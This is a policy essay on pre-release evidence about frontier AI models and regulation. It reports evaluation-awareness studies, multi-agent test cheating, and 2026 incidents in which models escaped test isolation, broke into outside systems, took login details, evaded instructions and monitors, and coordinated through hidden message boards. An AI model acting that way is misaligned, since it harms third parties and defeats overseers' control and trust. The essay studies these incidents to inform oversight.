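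To measure how easily a model can spot clues that it is being tested, Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It correctly labelled at least 98.9% of the records in every group of tests, and mislabelled only 5.4% of genuine conversations as tests. It seemed to rely mostly on obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". In tests for scheming, the model mentioned in its written reasoning that it might be facing an alignment test in 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use.

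Recognising a test does not always change a model's behaviour, but it could make that behaviour better or worse. A model might behave better because it expects someone to check. But in Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, every model that did serious harm had correctly concluded that the situation was at least partly fake, and this seems to have made harmful actions more likely. Test results may therefore make a model look more or less dangerous than it is.

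Tests are better evidence of what a model can do than of what it will do. If a checkpoint breaks into a system during a test, it has that ability whether or not it recognised that it was being tested. If it refuses, the tester learns much less, because the model might act differently elsewhere and further training might change it.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation removes most of these clues by using real conversations. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for genuine ones. The method is the strongest answer so far to Korzekwa's premise, because the researchers could compare their forecasts with what happened after release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) announced that the company had begun using it alongside its other checks before release.

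The method's best-known result needs some caution because it is based on only 13 cases. Williams and colleagues found that the method correctly predicted the direction of large changes in disallowed content in 12 of them (92%), while OpenAI's usual difficult prompts were right in 7. Two more wrong predictions would have lowered the method's score to 77%. Its score of 84% across all the kinds of misbehaviour the researchers tracked is a better guide.

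Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real service, including the way the model's tools worked. The researchers calculate that with a perfect copy of the environment, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Better engineering might therefore remove much of the error.

An agent is harder to simulate than a chatbot, because it may read files, run programs and send requests to other computers hundreds of times in one task. Letting an untested model do this on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another AI model generate the tools' replies, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. To measure realism, they had a third model compare a real session with a simulated one and pick the real one. At first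 it wrongly picked the simulated session only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator the original session, the relevant code, examples of past replies and read-only access to some network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

This part of the work matters for internal deployment because it suggests that a company could estimate how a new model would behave with its employees before giving it to them. But besides being realistic, the simulations need to produce forecasts that match later behaviour, and the researchers have much less evidence of this for agents than for chat.

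A more basic limit is that testing can miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including one, while a service that handled 100 million conversations a day would produce about ten a day. If testers saw no failures in 1 million conversations, they could say with 95% confidence only that the true rate was below about three in a million. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correcting for the imbalance. This works only if the old conversations contain the kind of situation that triggers the failure, and they may not if the model has new abilities or tools.

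The method does not require a finished model. Once a checkpoint had enough post-training to hold a conversation, a company could replay old conversations to it, and repeat this as training continued. However, the results would describe the checkpoint, not the finished model, and Williams and colleagues have compared forecasts with actual behaviour only for models that OpenAI went on to release. For now, companies can use the method to anticipate fairly common misbehaviour in familiar kinds of use.

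### Behaviour that appears in groups

A replayed chat involves one model and one person, but companies increasingly set many copies of a model to work together. Vaid tested whether agents that behave well alone also behave well in groups. The agents worked on programming problems where one of the tests checking their code was wrong, so no correct program could pass every test. The instructions told agents not to write code just to satisfy the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Cheating meant writing such code to pass the faulty test.

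Agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. Other agents worked in teams and could open a record of their teammates' earlier programs, each labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The model and the rule against cheating were the same in both cases.

In the first round, when the record was still empty and agents had no example to follow, a third of the agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the teams' instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When 68 agents worked alone with this sentence in their instructions, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams without it.

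Catching cheats did not reliably prevent more cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway. Cheating also carried over to new problems. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem cheated on the next in 70% of cases, even though the record for the new problem was empty, compared with 32% for agents that had seen no cheat.

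Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Cheating also depended on conditions. Vaid placed one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where no agent's work carried a label. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but stayed at 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

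The experiments are limited because every task was a programming problem with a single faulty test, and in most of them Vaid supplied the first cheat. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a case where nobody did. Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on 71 open mathematical problems, with a shared library of successful solutions. One agent found a flaw in the system that checked the answers, and a way to exploit it spread through the library and later through direct messages. Some agents were reluctant at first but adopted it under competitive pressure, while others reported the cheating.

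In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation similarly argues from real attacks, including the one on Hugging Face, that the safety properties of single agents often fail to carry over to groups. A regulator who received only single-agent results would have had no warning of most of the cheating that Vaid found.

Testing can also reveal such behaviour, as Vaid's experiments did, and a company could run similar tests on a model before release. Vaid recommends that evaluators of frontier models let agents see the graded work of others. It is hard to know which conditions to copy, since a single sentence about how the system accepted code raised the rate of cheating from about 6% to 44%. Companies that use teams of agents for their own research, as DeepMind did, create many such conditions before release, and their records of that work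 may reveal behaviour that no tester thought to look for.

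## Would the information arrive before the harm?

Evidence from development can predict some kinds of misbehaviour, but it is useful only if it reaches someone who can act in time. That depends first on whether models do any harm before release. In January 2025 METR criticised the habit of "treating undeployed AI systems as completely safe". In 2026 several companies found that models they were training or testing had broken into other organisations' computers.

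### The incidents of 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) give the companies' own accounts of the most serious cases. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails that the Australian government released to reconstruct another case, involving a portal that holds statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

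| Model | Date | Stage | Damage | Company noticed | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | Hacking test before release | Broke into outside systems | August | September |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April or later | Hacking test | Copied login details and user data; deleted records | 24 July | 30 July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | April or later | Hacking test | Ran malicious software on 15 systems; entered a security company's database | 24 July | 30 July |
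| Anthropic research model | April or later | Hacking test | Broke into one company's application | 24 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI agent (Medicare portal) | 19 June | Research task in training or testing | Read non-public files | By 12 August | By 24 September |
| OpenAI research model (Hugging Face) | 10–13 July | Hacking test | Ran code on dozens of servers; copied some private data | 19 July | 21 July |

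In every case the AI company found out only after the damage. OpenAI took about a week to notice the Hugging Face breach. Hugging Face publicly reported an intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own models. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents within a day. At first it could reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

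That search missed some of the relevant records, and Anthropic found the January incident only in August, while collecting material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 on 5 February without knowing that an early version had just broken into real systems.

The Medicare breach happened while OpenAI's agent was researching medical spending, not during a hacking test. The agent read parts of internal files and created a small test file on the server, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records or personal information. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, yet it did not email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it a day and a half later. *OpenAI Agent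 Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported the government's announcement on 24 September.

OpenAI had started a public list of such cases a week earlier. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first six, some of which harmed nobody. During one training run, for example, a model left notes 27 times telling itself to ignore its normal constraints. By mid-October the list had grown to 19 cases, most from May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In June an internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had refused it access. On 26 June another spent cryptocurrency from a wallet its testers had not given it, and OpenAI discovered this in September. The list is voluntary, so it may be incomplete.

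Outsiders sometimes noticed problems first. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had used a nearly abandoned German programming wiki as a private message board for about two months, making more than 15,000 edits. Independent researchers exposed this in September, although the wiki's moderators had begun deleting the pages in June.

Other developers have had similar incidents. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026) includes Meta among the companies whose models tried to cheat in hacking tests. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed one of its models had entered another company's systems during a test. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

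These cases show that a model can do harm before release, but not that it can do catastrophic harm. The victims lost some data and a good deal of working time, which falls far short of California's definition of a catastrophic risk.

### Whether better containment would be enough

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because a set-up error had left the models connected to the internet. If that explanation is right, companies mainly need to isolate their test environments properly.

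The contractor Irregular built all the tests in which Anthropic's models got out. According to OpenAI (2026), an error at Irregular also let an OpenAI model break into a real website whose name matched the fictional target's. Several of the year's incidents came from one contractor's test environment, so they amount to fewer independent warnings than they seem to.

By September, Anthropic had partly withdrawn its explanation. It still believed that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but it no longer took the models' stated belief that they were in a simulation at face value. Its researchers restarted the models at various points in the recorded runs and changed the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous. The research model had stopped by itself in the original run, which Anthropic had found encouraging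 in July, but it carried on in most of the repeats. Opus 4.7 was easier to deter, and attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

The Hugging Face breach fits the explanation less well, because OpenAI had tried to isolate its models but they got out. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, security staff began closing the gaps in that isolation. By 8 July the agents had regained internet access, and two days later they were sharing Hugging Face users' login details. Containment that works for one model may not work for a more capable one, and a company may learn this only when the containment fails.

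Isolation can also make a test less informative. In July the British government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access during a hacking test to bring conditions closer to a real attacker's. The news agency AAP reported that the institute ran the test 122 times and found 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and an OpenAI model for the other two. The institute found no real-world harm. A sealed environment would have prevented these actions, but the testers would have learned less about how the models behave with internet access.

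OpenAI later found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same test if they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Companies often remove such protections from hacking tests to measure what the model itself can do. That is reasonable, but it means that a model may have the fewest safeguards when its developer knows least about it.

Better containment would probably have prevented most of these incidents. But a company has to put containment in place before release, so a law that takes effect at release cannot require it. The containment argument is a good reason to prefer rules about secure testing to more ambitious development rules, but it is no reason to regulate only released products.

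### How long only insiders know a model

Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects 24 incidents from public documents, including 13 from the system card for Mythos Preview. METR believes most of the 24 happened during real use. Some of those 13 probably happened during those six weeks, but outsiders could not read about them until Anthropic published the card.

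This period has no natural end if a company never intends to release the model, as with the research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach.

Even when a company does plan a release, outside testers usually see the model late and briefly. miclchen collected published figures on how long they had:

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
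| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days to 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

These figures may be unreliable, because an AI model compiled them and miclchen only spot-checked them. They are also incomplete, because many developers publish no figure. But they are well below the European Code of Practice's 20 business days. Only METR's work on GPT-5 came close. METR received the model four weeks before release and spent three weeks testing it.

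If a company uses a model for six weeks before launch and gives it to an outside tester for the last eight days, the tester has it for about a fifth of that time. The tester's version may also differ from the one staff have been using.

The testing of Opus 4.6 shows how little a short test can add. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long. The British institute had three working days to test the model. Neither could have asked about the January break-in, because Anthropic did not know about it. Longer access would have helped with the experiments, but only a search of the company's test records could have revealed the break-in.

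### How far models advance between reports

METR reported in November 2026 that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. If the growth is steady, the time horizon increases over any period by a factor of

2^(days ÷ 110)

For a quarter of 91 days, this gives 2^0.83, or about 1.8. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks, so after another quarter the figure would be about 48 hours. The same calculation for other periods gives these results:

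| Period | Days | Growth | From 27 hours to |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's incident deadline | 3 | 1.02 times | 27.5 hours |
| Anthropic's voluntary waiting period | 14 | 1.1 times | 29.5 hours |
| California's incident deadline | 15 | 1.1 times | 30 hours |
| Internal use of Mythos Preview | 42 | 1.3 times | 35 hours |
| Proposed 60-day waiting period | 60 | 1.5 times | 39 hours |
| Quarterly summary | 91 | 1.8 times | 48 hours |

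A regulator who relies on quarterly summaries may therefore be judging a company's safeguards by what its models could do when they handled tasks little more than half as long as they can now. The incident deadlines are much better, since the length of tasks models can handle grows by only about 2% in 72 hours and 10% in 15 days. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends requiring companies to report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, which would also avoid most of the problem.

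The calculation has several limits. METR's tasks are largely software problems, and the November figures come from problems with checkable answers, so the trend may not hold for work that is harder to score. The trend is also based on tasks that models complete only half the time, which is too unreliable for many uses. Finally, it describes progress across the frontier, while one company's models may barely improve for two months and then jump in ability when a new one finishes training, perhaps the day after the company has sent in a report.

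Above all, the trend measures ability, not danger. A model that can handle longer tasks may behave better than its predecessor, as Claude Mythos 5.1 did in Anthropic's simulations. But longer tasks give a badly behaved model more opportunity to cause harm. The runs in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems lasted about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

Damage can happen much faster than either reporting or progress. Mythos 5's malicious package was available for about an hour. The agents that attacked Hugging Face went from sharing login details to controlling parts of its systems in two days. Even a 72-hour reporting deadline is too long to stop an attack like that, though the report may still help prevent the next one.

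### Which duties would have helped

A reporting deadline would have made little difference in Anthropic's three July cases. The company published them six days after finding them, well within California's 15-day limit and only three days later than New York's rule would require. Most of the delay came before that, when nobody was looking for incidents. If companies had been required to monitor hacking tests as they ran, a regulator might have learned of the April incidents in April and the Opus 4.6 incident in January, before that model's release. The British institute's experience suggests such monitoring is realistic. Its security monitoring raised an alarm three days after its test began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

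For the Medicare breach, a deadline would have helped somewhat. If the clock had started on 12 August, a report would have been due on 15 August under a 72-hour rule and on 27 August under a 15-day rule. Officials would have heard 26 or 14 days sooner than they did, but still 57 or 69 days after the breach. The law would also have had to cover an incident like this one, and OpenAI or a regulator elsewhere would have had to send the report to Australia.

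Earlier reporting could have made the most difference at Hugging Face. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note for other agents in a software store that OpenAI's models shared, which the agents later used as a message board. On 26 May an agent gained unauthorised internet access. An OpenAI team noticed both in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know how significant the behaviours were.

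If a law had required companies to report such near misses within 15 days, a report would have been due by 15 June, even if the team saw the behaviour as late as 31 May. That was four days before the Medicare breach and 25 days before the agents began using Hugging Face users' login details. Under a 72-hour rule, the report would have been due 37 days before the Hugging Face attack.

This is the best case in the record for earlier reporting, but such reporting depends on someone recognising the near miss. OpenAI's managers did not, and a company cannot be expected to report an event it considers a curiosity. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes OpenAI as saying that developers have no "clear standard for how to report misalignment" seen in training and testing. A regulator would have to specify which events to report, such as any internet access that a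 test was supposed to exclude. An embedded evaluator might have helped by asking the team what it had seen. The evidence also comes mainly from OpenAI, because it asked METR and Redwood Research to review only the events of 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026).

Other proposals would have done less. Compute accounts would have shown that large tests were running, but not that the agents had escaped from them. A check before release would have missed the research model. A waiting period would not have stopped any of the incidents in the table, since they all happened during training or testing, which would continue during the wait.

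The reports alone would not have prevented harm, because someone would still have had to read them, understand the danger and make the company change its tests. The duties most likely to have prevented the incidents directly are isolation and live monitoring. OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. Staff who can stop a test could act within a day, but a government agency that has to be told first would need much longer. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

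These claims are somewhat optimistic because both companies tested their monitors on incidents they already understood. OpenAI had improved its monitor with this type of behaviour in mind. When Anthropic tried a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event, it missed the Mythos 5 attack because, like the model, it wrongly concluded that nothing was real. Other monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the company's changes to security and training after the incidents. A regulator could require such monitoring, ideally tested on attacks the company has not seen.

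### What a waiting period gives time to learn

A waiting period is meant to give staff time to find a model's faults. Some faults appear quickly under the right test. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* points out that others appear only when a model works for a long time. Short tests may miss these faults.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a famous mathematical conjecture in May. Staff then began using it on a limited scale. In one research exercise, they told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but it spent an hour finding a way past its restrictions and posted them on a public website. Earlier models had given up. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other researchers had already copied the method, and six later record-breaking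 entries in a public contest cite it.

OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this kind of behaviour. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures it had seen, and trained the model to remember its instructions during long sessions. It also added a monitor that assesses a whole session instead of one action at a time. When staff replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards missed a few unwanted actions, all of which OpenAI judged minor. The company then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious evasion.

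A 14-day wait is long enough for many tests that each last 34 hours, like the run in Anthropic's incidents, because a company can run hundreds of copies of the model at once. It is too short for a task that takes the model two weeks, because the wait would end before anyone had studied the results. Sixty days would allow a few such tests with some repairs in between, although each repair would restart the wait under Anna Wang's version of the rule.

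Behaviour that develops among many agents is harder to plan for. At OpenAI, agents left the first note on 12 May and used Hugging Face login details on 10 July, 59 days later. After OpenAI cleared the message board, the agents went from a new board to the same point in only two days. A two-week test in May would have shown agents leaving notes and perhaps reaching the internet, but not attacking another company, so testers would have had to recognise the early signs as dangerous.

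A waiting period would also give staff time to search the records of training and testing. The long delays in 2026 happened mostly because the companies started looking late. Once Anthropic started, it found three incidents in a day. OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach within 22 days of announcing its part in the Hugging Face attack. A thorough search takes longer, as Anthropic's missed incident shows, and 60 days would allow much more time for it than 14. A rule could require the company to finish the search before the wait ended.

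Searching records and running longer tests cannot replace real use, which is how OpenAI found the faults in its long-running model. Wang's rule would allow only testing during the wait, so such faults might first appear when staff start using the model to work on its successor. California's SB 27 would let customers use the model in the meantime and forbid only its use in automating frontier research. That would give the company more chance to learn from use, but it would expose the public to undiscovered faults. A compromise would let a few staff use the model for ordinary work during the wait, with close monitoring and no access to the systems that train new models.

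## Would the information be honest, and would anyone act on it?

Most duties proposed for AI developers rely on records the developers create themselves. A shorter deadline or a longer waiting period helps only if those records are honest. A duty to report can make them less honest, because a company that must report every dangerous finding has a reason to look for fewer of them.

### How a reporting duty can spoil the evidence

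Companies can weaken their records without lying. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes a legal guide for businesses warning that an engineer who emails a supervisor about a possible design fault may later "implicate the company" in a lawsuit. The warning has some basis. In *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a case about a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear-end collision, Ford's internal documents about the danger helped the injured passenger win.

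An engineer who follows this advice will raise the concern in a meeting instead of writing it down. The company may still fix the fault, but an auditor who arrives six months later will find no record of the concern. Lawyers may also edit a risk assessment until nothing in it could hurt the company in court, which usually makes it less useful to a regulator.

A company can also follow the wording of a rule while ignoring its purpose. Suppose a law requires a risk assessment before staff use a new model extensively. The company could assign it to a compliance team that has never used the model, and let staff start as soon as the team has filled in the form. An official who checked the file would find a signed assessment with the right date.

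A company's failure to look for incidents is the hardest of these problems to detect. Anthropic found its models' break-ins by searching its test records. A company that hadn't searched would have had nothing to report and would have seemed safer. If officials treat a high number of reported incidents as a sign of a dangerous company, they reward the companies that search least. A law can reduce this problem by requiring companies to search their records and to state how many they searched and how.

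### What planning rules did in factories

California's SB 53 is an example of management-based regulation, which the scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lazer analysed in 2003. Regulators more often prescribe a technology, such as a filter, or limit a result, such as the amount of pollution. Management-based regulation requires each firm to study its own operations, set its own goals and procedures for reducing risk, and document them. Coglianese and Lazer thought it suited industries where firms differ a lot and regulators struggle to measure results. Results are certainly hard to measure in frontier AI.

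Coglianese and Nash (2006) describe a voluntary version, the American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. Managers must assess possible accidents, write an emergency plan, train their staff and inform the surrounding community of the risks. The programme does not specify what safety equipment to install or what level of safety a plant must reach.

Planning duties like these could easily produce only paperwork. The best evidence that they can do more is *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007), a study of 14 American states that adopted such rules for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. Bennear compared just over 31,000 manufacturing plants, some subject to the rules and some not. Plants under the rules reduced their toxic releases by more pounds than the others did, and were more likely to change their production so that it created less pollution in the first place.

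The plants reported their own pollution, so the figures call for caution. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a study of pollution prevention plans, notes that closer monitoring can make reported releases rise or fall, depending on whether regulators can verify the figures. Suppose a plant releases 100,000 pounds of a chemical a year but reports only 60,000. An inspector starts checking, so the plant cuts its releases to 80,000 pounds and reports them all. Its pollution has fallen by 20%, but its reported pollution has risen by a third. Without the inspector, the plant could have shown an improvement just by changing its estimates. The changes in production that Bennear found suggest that much of the improvement was real, though the plants reported those changes themselves too.

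AI companies would be harder to check than chemical plants. Plants can all report solvent in pounds, but AI companies have no common unit for deception or loss of control. Officials can sample the air outside a factory without asking its owner, but they need a company's permission to test its internal models. Bennear could compare thousands of plants in states with and without such rules. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and SB 53 covers the largest American ones, so nobody will be able to measure its effect in the same way.

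### Rules that create evidence

Regulation can also produce new knowledge. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) makes this claim about drug approval, citing the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski. On her account, people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency required companies to provide evidence before selling them. Companies then paid for the research, and a field of expertise grew up around it. The FDA also rewrites companies' documents for the public and keeps databases of clinical trials and harmful side effects. AI Now Institute suggests that AI may be poorly understood for a similar reason, because companies have little incentive to be transparent and no regulator requires the research.

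The historical claim is plausible but hard to test, since medicine was also advancing for other reasons. The comparison with AI also has limits. The AI Now Institute thinks the FDA's methods transfer best to AI products with a specific use, where someone can check whether the product works. It may be impossible to list in advance the potential harms of the general-purpose models underlying these products, a difficulty Carpenter and Ezell also raise.

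The FDA's influence also depends on its control over sales. The agency has the most power just before it approves a drug, and much less once the drug is on the market. Doctors and insurers act as a further check, since they can refuse to prescribe or pay for a drug they think does not help. A model that an AI company uses only internally never reaches any of these checks. AI Now Institute also warns against copying the way the FDA funds its reviews. Drug companies pay for the reviews through fees, and the agency must regularly submit its budgets to those companies, which may give them leverage over it. An industry levy for AI evaluators would need to avoid giving AI companies similar leverage.

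Casper and colleagues think governments can start producing evidence about AI without an approval system. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Limited scientific understanding can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but Casper and colleagues argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because those rules produce the missing information.

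They list 15 goals for such rules. Developers would register their frontier models even if they never released them, and would document their computing power, security and procedures for shutting a model down. Courts could compare a company's records with those of its competitors, so a company that had written as little as possible would look bad beside a more careful one. By their count, as of February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine of the goals and the United States had adopted one, a government AI institute. None of the seven jurisdictions they examined let courts compare companies' records in this way. California and New York have since passed laws that serve several of the goals.

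The main objection is that these rules burden companies before anyone has shown that a risk exists. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in 2024 that governments should depart from existing rules only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI", meaning the risks it adds to those of other computer systems. Until then, companies would have to comply without knowing whether the rules bring any benefit, and their records might later justify stricter rules or a lawsuit.

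Casper and colleagues answer that process rules usually cost far less than substantive ones, and that the major developers have already promised to do much of what the rules would require. If the evidence later leads to stricter rules, that will be because it persuaded policymakers. Casper and colleagues also point out that voluntary disclosure leaves gaps. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause.

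This answer is convincing for registration, which costs little more than filling in a form, but less so for independent assessments, which are also on the list and cost far more. But Casado's condition is very hard to meet for a model that stays inside the company, because outsiders need the company's information to measure the risk. To address the concern about cost, a law could exempt small developers and expire after a few years unless officials could name decisions that the reports had changed.

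### Aircraft, reactors and banks

Even if a documentation requirement is well designed, someone has to check the documents. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers' own employees do much of the certification work on a new design. Boeing's 737 MAX had new software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

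The FAA delegates this work partly because a manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best. SB 53 lets AI companies design their own risk assessments for much the same reason. Delegation is most dangerous when a company changes a design late and only its own staff understand what the change means, which happens all the time in AI development. The FAA had an easier task in that engineers already knew a critical system should not depend on one sensor, so an independent expert with the full facts could have objected. AI has few rules of this kind. Crashes are also public, while a failure inside an AI company may stay hidden.

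Kwon and Casper contrast AI regulation with nuclear power, where resident inspectors work on site for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and can see monitoring data in real time. The inspectors are government employees, so the plant's owner cannot dismiss them.

Inspectors can still miss things. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had developed over years while inspectors were on site. In 2006 the operator agreed to pay $28 million over false statements its employees had made to the regulator.

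A reactor inspector knows what the temperature and pressure should be, but an inspector at an AI company would have few such numbers and would face a system that changes much faster. Some of the most useful checks would still be simple, such as confirming each day that test machines had no route to the internet and that the monitoring software was running. Failures of this sort contributed to most of the serious incidents of 2026.

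Large banks have government examiners, whom Amodei cited as a precedent for embedded evaluators. Examiners can read a bank's confidential files, and their agency can order the bank to correct faults. But Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had found problems but had not done enough to make the bank fix them quickly. People with the legal power to act therefore had largely accurate information before the collapse.

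Bank supervisors also have tools that would be hard to reproduce for AI. They can measure a bank's capital against a legal minimum, and if the bank fails, another agency can take it over and pay insured depositors. No agency has a comparable procedure for taking control of a dangerous model, and insurance cannot undo a large cyberattack.

### When disclosure leads to an investigation

OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in July 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an investigation of AI companies that summer and confirmed it on 30 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). Company leaders had signed the self-regulation accord at the White House the day before (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026).

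Two weeks later, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic document demands of more than 50 pages each, covering security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) explains that such demands help the government gather evidence for possible lawsuits. Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that on 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other AI companies. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

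The FTC is using its power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. A deception case compares what a company told people with what it did, so the company's safety statements are central. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*, expects system cards and incident logs to serve as evidence in such cases. This should make companies more careful about claiming their models are safe. But it could also make them claim less, since a company that never promised to isolate its tests is harder to accuse of deception when a model gets out. SB 53 partly prevents this by requiring large developers to publish a safety plan, although they can still keep the plan's promises modest.

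There is no clear sign yet that the investigation has discouraged disclosure. OpenAI kept adding cases to its public list after the FTC confirmed the investigation, and told reporters it would "engage constructively" with the agency, according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026). But most cases on the list date from May and June, so OpenAI probably recorded many of them before it knew about the investigation. The effect on new records will take longer to appear, and outsiders may never see it.

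The greatest risk is to companies' voluntary searches of their own records. No law required Anthropic to search its records in July. Now that such findings have led to demands for documents and testimony, a company's lawyers might advise against a similar search, or run it themselves to try to keep the results confidential. Anthropic has already warned investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design, as Curi reports.

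Investigations could also limit what evaluators learn. The FTC plans to request information from METR, according to Bot Mutiny. If investigators can obtain an embedded evaluator's notes, employees may speak less freely to the evaluator.

In an investigation, the FTC can obtain documents that a company would never publish, and a company that destroys them after receiving a demand risks a much more serious case. The FTC's powers are therefore better suited to uncovering what companies already know than to encouraging them to find out more.

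### What protection for reporters would change

Aviation has a system that encourages reporting. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others about mistakes and near misses. It removes the names before sharing what it has learned. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) will generally not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's licence. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and the FAA can still investigate using other evidence.

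A version for AI might let a company report a near miss to a body with no power to punish it. The regulator would promise not to base a penalty on the report if the company reported promptly and fixed the problem. Protection would not cover deliberate violations or concealment, and victims could still sue. OpenAI could have used such a system for the near misses its staff noticed in late May. The break-in at the Medicare portal would be different, because the victim needed to know about it whatever the consequences for OpenAI.

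Immunity removes only the legal reason for staying silent. It would not have helped OpenAI's leaders see how significant the May events were. A body that received reports from several companies might have recognised the pattern sooner, which is probably the strongest argument for copying the aviation system.

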